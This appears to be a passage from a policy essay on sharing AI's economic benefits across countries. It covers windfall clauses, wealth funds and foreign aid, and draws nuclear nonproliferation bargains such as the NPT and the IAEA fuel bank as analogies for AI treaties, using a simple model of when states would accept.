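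OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it restructured and gave investors ordinary shares. SoftBank had made part of a very large investment conditional on the restructuring, which is direct evidence of the investor problem. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It said it would start by spending $25 billion on health and on protection against AI's risks. Medical research could help people in poor countries, but the foundation didn't reserve any of the money for them. Still, its stake is already valuable, whereas a windfall clause might never have paid anything.

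The Windfall Trust would make everyone alive a beneficiary, so it would pay people abroad by design. A nonprofit now uses the name, but it does research and policy work and has no windfall to distribute.

Public wealth funds have attracted more political interest. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a US fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and could pay the returns to citizens. Foreigners would get nothing, as with Norway's oil fund, which invests worldwide but saves the proceeds for Norwegians. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a broader fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone in the world votes and dividends.

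Shares pay out much sooner than a windfall clause. NVIDIA pays a quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share on roughly 24 billion shares, so a fund with 10% of them would receive about $2.4 billion a year, more than the $1.8 billion NVIDIA would owe under the clause. But buying 10% of NVIDIA would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and boards tend to resist outsiders who build up large voting stakes.

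Governments could themselves pay for a global fund, such as the proposed Global Fund for AI, but the record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income, and as a group they have never met it. According to the OECD, its main donor countries gave $212 billion in 2024, or 0.33% of their combined income, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target. The United States and several other donors have made large cuts since then, so the current share is almost certainly lower.

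Reaching 0.7% in 2024 would have taken about $240 billion more. NVIDIA's illustrative payment would cover less than 1% of that gap, while the imaginary company of 2060 would owe about twice the gap (more, after adjusting for inflation). The clause is designed for an extreme future and would do little for poor countries before then.

Aid also depends on a new budget decision every year, and foreigners don't vote in the donor's elections. A fund that owns shares avoids that problem because it collects dividends without asking a parliament for money, although the host country could still tax or freeze them. Governments have fallen short on aid for half a century, so they are unlikely to buy shares in companies such as NVIDIA for the rest of the world. A young AI company could give a global fund shares while they are still cheap, but shares in the leading developers are already expensive.

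## Trading AI benefits for restraint on the model of Atoms for Peace

In a nonproliferation bargain, states give up or limit a dangerous technology and get its peaceful benefits in return. Voters who won't fund foreign aid may still fund such a bargain for their own safety. Most proposals for an AI bargain draw on the nuclear one, which governments took more than twenty years to reach and several later broke.

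### The nuclear bargain

The first and most demanding proposal was the Baruch Plan, which the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control every dangerous nuclear activity worldwide, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both positions made sense, since the United States didn't want to disarm before it could check Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union didn't want to allow inspections while only the Americans had the bomb.

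*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower asked for much less. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for power, farming and medicine. In practice, governments mostly dealt with each other directly. The United States gave dozens of countries training, research reactors and fuel, and the recipients promised to use this help peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear technology and check that nobody used its help for military purposes.

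The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, extended the exchange of nuclear technology for restraint to all its members. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members to help each other get it, but sets no amounts or deadlines. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

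A country that fears losing its supply of reactor fuel has a reason to build an enrichment plant, which can also make material for a bomb. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, stocked in 2019, is meant to remove that reason. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. A country that passes the agency's inspections and loses its supply for political reasons can buy the fuel at the market price, without giving up the right to enrich its own uranium. Donors paid about $150 million to set up the bank.

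| Arrangement | What the nuclear powers offered | What other countries offered | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | Their bombs, after controls were working | Control over their own nuclear programmes | Nearly everything |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | Reactors, fuel and training | A promise of peaceful use | Some of the supplied equipment |
| NPT, 1970 | Peaceful technology and talks on disarmament | Any future bomb | Nuclear material in countries without bombs |
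| Fuel bank, 2019 | A reserve of fuel at the market price | Continued compliance with inspections | The stock, and the buyer's compliance |

Under the NPT, inspectors check only the obligations of countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA can check whether Brazil has diverted uranium, but no inspector measures whether Brazil has received enough technology or whether the nuclear powers are negotiating seriously on disarmament. Even the inspections had a large gap. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

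### The AI versions

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) stays close to Eisenhower's idea. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of states whose members would have to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips and large cloud services away from states that refuse to join. Poorer members could choose among cheap access to models, help with adapting them, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these members to help write the terms from the start, because many people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's programmes delivered too little.

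Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower exchange. An international agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that meet the standards. New chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a country that stocked up and then left would soon fall behind. The main benefit is permission to buy chips, which is worth a lot to Saudi Arabia but very little to a country that can't afford them. However, the agency would also have the job of promoting access.

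In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an arrangement closer to the Baruch Plan. Only one highly secure institution would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban training runs above a compute limit everywhere else and share whatever the institution produced. Hausenloy and his co-authors expect its first products to be scientific results, such as medical breakthroughs. These are unusually well suited to sharing, because giving a cure to one more country costs almost nothing and doesn't help anyone build a rival AI. The proposal sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban, although the Baruch Plan failed because governments couldn't agree on it.

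Draft treaties have been vaguer about benefits than about limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Its preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, and only members could own chips that might be dangerous if unsupervised. Most countries would therefore gain only permission to keep what they already have. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has a separate article on benefit sharing, but it only commits states to work in good faith on distributing the benefits, which is the same weakness as in Article IV of the NPT.

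Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, considers what the United States could offer without losing its lead, such as models one to three generations old, narrow models for tasks such as health care, and defences against biological weapons. Justen calls this benefit sharing and distinguishes it from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. Unmonitored access to the best American models would be an example of power sharing. A country with a serious AI programme of its own might not give it up for benefit sharing alone.

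### When a country would accept

A simple example with invented numbers helps explain why. Suppose a country is offered a share of AI's benefits worth *S*, and believes with probability *q* that the share will arrive. If it stays out, it has a chance *p* of building a system worth *W*, and the attempt costs *c*. It joins if

*qS* ≥ *pW* − *c*

Let *W* be 1,000 and *c* be 60. A country with a 10% chance of success expects 100 − 60 = 40 from going alone. It accepts an offer of 100 if it thinks the promise is at least 40% likely to hold. A country with a 40% chance expects 340, so it refuses the same offer even if it trusts the promise completely.

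Sharing can also weaken the bargain. If the technology the weaker country receives raises its chance of success from 10% to 15%, going alone becomes worth 90. It will then stay only if it is at least 90% sure of getting the rest of what it was promised.

Threats, by contrast, lower the minimum offer the weaker country should accept. If export controls cut its chance of succeeding alone to 6%, going alone is worth nothing and it should accept almost any offer. It would then be agreeing mainly because of the controls, and the deal could hardly be called sharing.

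If governments share AI benefits only in exchange for restraint, they reward countries for the trouble they could cause and have no reason to include the poorest ones. Chad, for example, has practically no chance of building frontier AI, so it gives up nothing by joining. O'Keefe avoids this conclusion by adding other reasons to share, including a moral duty and the need to compete with Chinese development offers, which could come with fewer conditions. The World Internet Conference, for instance, takes the technology-transfer provisions of a world trade agreement as its precedent for sending compute and algorithms to developing countries.

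The bargain probably suits countries that have money and ambition but depend on imported chips. American think tanks have recommended similar deals. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) recommended secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep both countries from overtaking the United States in compute.

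This kind of trade would be hard to make with China, which would give up a great deal by accepting restraint because its models are close behind those of the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates the gap at about seven months.

The formula leaves out the fear of a rival's victory and the fear of a disaster that hurts everyone, both of which matter for China. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, includes both. According to Hatz, its model combines an arms race with a patent race. The competitors weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, they can't be sure who will succeed, and being first brings an advantage. As in Bova and colleagues' model of the windfall clause, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Extra spending on safety can even backfire, because it encourages them to deploy less mature systems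 sooner.

If the model is right and the agreement later collapses, help that lets a laggard catch up could be worse than no help. But leaving a rival behind is also dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development, though people playing a game are weak evidence about governments.

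Fear of disaster can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose the stronger country in the example comes to believe that going alone adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 3,000. Its expected gain from going alone falls by 300, from 340 to 40, so it would now accept the offer it refused. Agreement about the danger may therefore do more to secure a deal than a bigger offer. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly expect no broad AI treaty until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

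Whether rivals can see each other's progress also matters. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms can race or hold back, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep holding back. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. Sharing this information takes little effort and doesn't require either side to give away a model.

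### Did peaceful nuclear aid spread the bomb?

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied the heavy water to run it. India had promised to use both peacefully, and it described the explosion as peaceful. The suppliers had not required IAEA inspections of the reactor. They responded to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export rules. In 2008 the same group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had never signed the NPT, which gave countries that had kept their side of the treaty reason to question what they had gained by it.

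A single case can't show whether nuclear aid generally spreads weapons, but two studies have looked across many countries. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) statistically analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined the IAEA's own technical assistance since the early 1970s. It found that countries that got help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and handling of reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons.

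A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, so part of the correlation may exist because the desire for weapons led to the assistance. Statistical controls for threats and wealth reduce this problem, but researchers can't measure a secret intention.

Nicholas Miller reached a different result in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes from the 1950s to 2000, and found that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He agrees that a programme adds to a country's technical ability, but argues that it also attracts attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and makes sanctions more damaging because the country depends on foreign fuel and parts.

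These findings can all be true. Fuhrmann counted agreements, Brown and Kaplow counted assistance projects, and Miller looked at energy programmes, which tie a country to its suppliers for decades. In the example, aid raises *p*, the chance of success, while dependence raises *c*, the cost of going alone. If shared technology raises *p* to 15% but dependence raises *c* from 60 to 110, going alone is worth 40 again and the bargain is as safe as before.

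For AI, this favours access to hosted services over gifts of chips and training methods. A country whose ministries use a foreign model every day loses access to it when it leaves the agreement, while a country that has received a computing cluster and the skill to use it may lose much less. But many governments in the Global South want to escape the dependence that would keep the bargain stable.

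### How far the analogy holds

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA plans its inspections to detect the loss of eight kilograms, which it treats as roughly enough for one bomb. An AI model can be stolen by copying it, so nothing goes missing. Recipients could likewise copy a shared model and keep it after leaving the agreement. O'Keefe recognizes this danger and says that benefits must help the recipient without letting it leave with the assets.

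Supporters of an AI bargain mostly reply that governments should control chips, which they can count. Belfield argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies. Governments would also have to control only a few of the world's chips, since the best AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

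Counting chips becomes less useful as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cluster one twenty-seventh the size could do the same job after three years. They propose restricting research into better methods, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for, since the same chips can run a clinic's assistant or train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

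O'Keefe concedes that denying a country chips is a harsher penalty than denying it highly enriched uranium, because chips have so many harmless uses. A country can run a modern economy without weapons-grade uranium, but it may not be able to do so without AI for much longer. The harsher penalty makes membership more attractive, but it also makes excluding a poor country harder to defend.

Ownership is another difference. In 1953 the American government owned the country's nuclear material and could promise it to others. Private companies own today's frontier models. The government can stop them from serving foreigners, as it did in June 2026, but to give a model away it would have to pay or compel the company. Its agreements with the companies so far fall well short of that. The accord that six AI firms signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls,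 audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). O'Keefe regards private ownership as an advantage for safety rules, because he expects states to regulate companies more strictly than their own projects.

Either side can break its promise. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI agreement could not switch off each other's machines, and concludes that they would keep to it mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. The notice would give the other members just enough time to respond.

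Hardware could make it harder for recipients to cheat. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party keeps renewing its approval, so a country that left the agreement would lose the use of its chips. But the supplier could also cut off a country that had done nothing wrong. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone cuts off a country would protect recipients better, provided that the supplier's allies don't hold all the votes.

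Nothing comparable binds the supplier. Justen worries that a country with sufficiently advanced AI could break its commitments with few consequences, and that other countries might refuse a good deal because they expect this. Even smaller doubts mean the supplier has to offer more. A country that needs an offer of 100 if it sees a 40% chance that the promise will be kept needs 200 if it sees a 20% chance. The June withdrawal probably reduced trust in the supplier's promises.

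An AI counterpart to the fuel bank could restore some of that trust. It might be a data centre in a neutral country, open to any member that passes its inspections but loses its supplier. It would be harder to maintain than the fuel bank, because the uranium stored in Kazakhstan will still be good fuel in twenty years, while the chips would need replacing every few years and would come from the same few suppliers.
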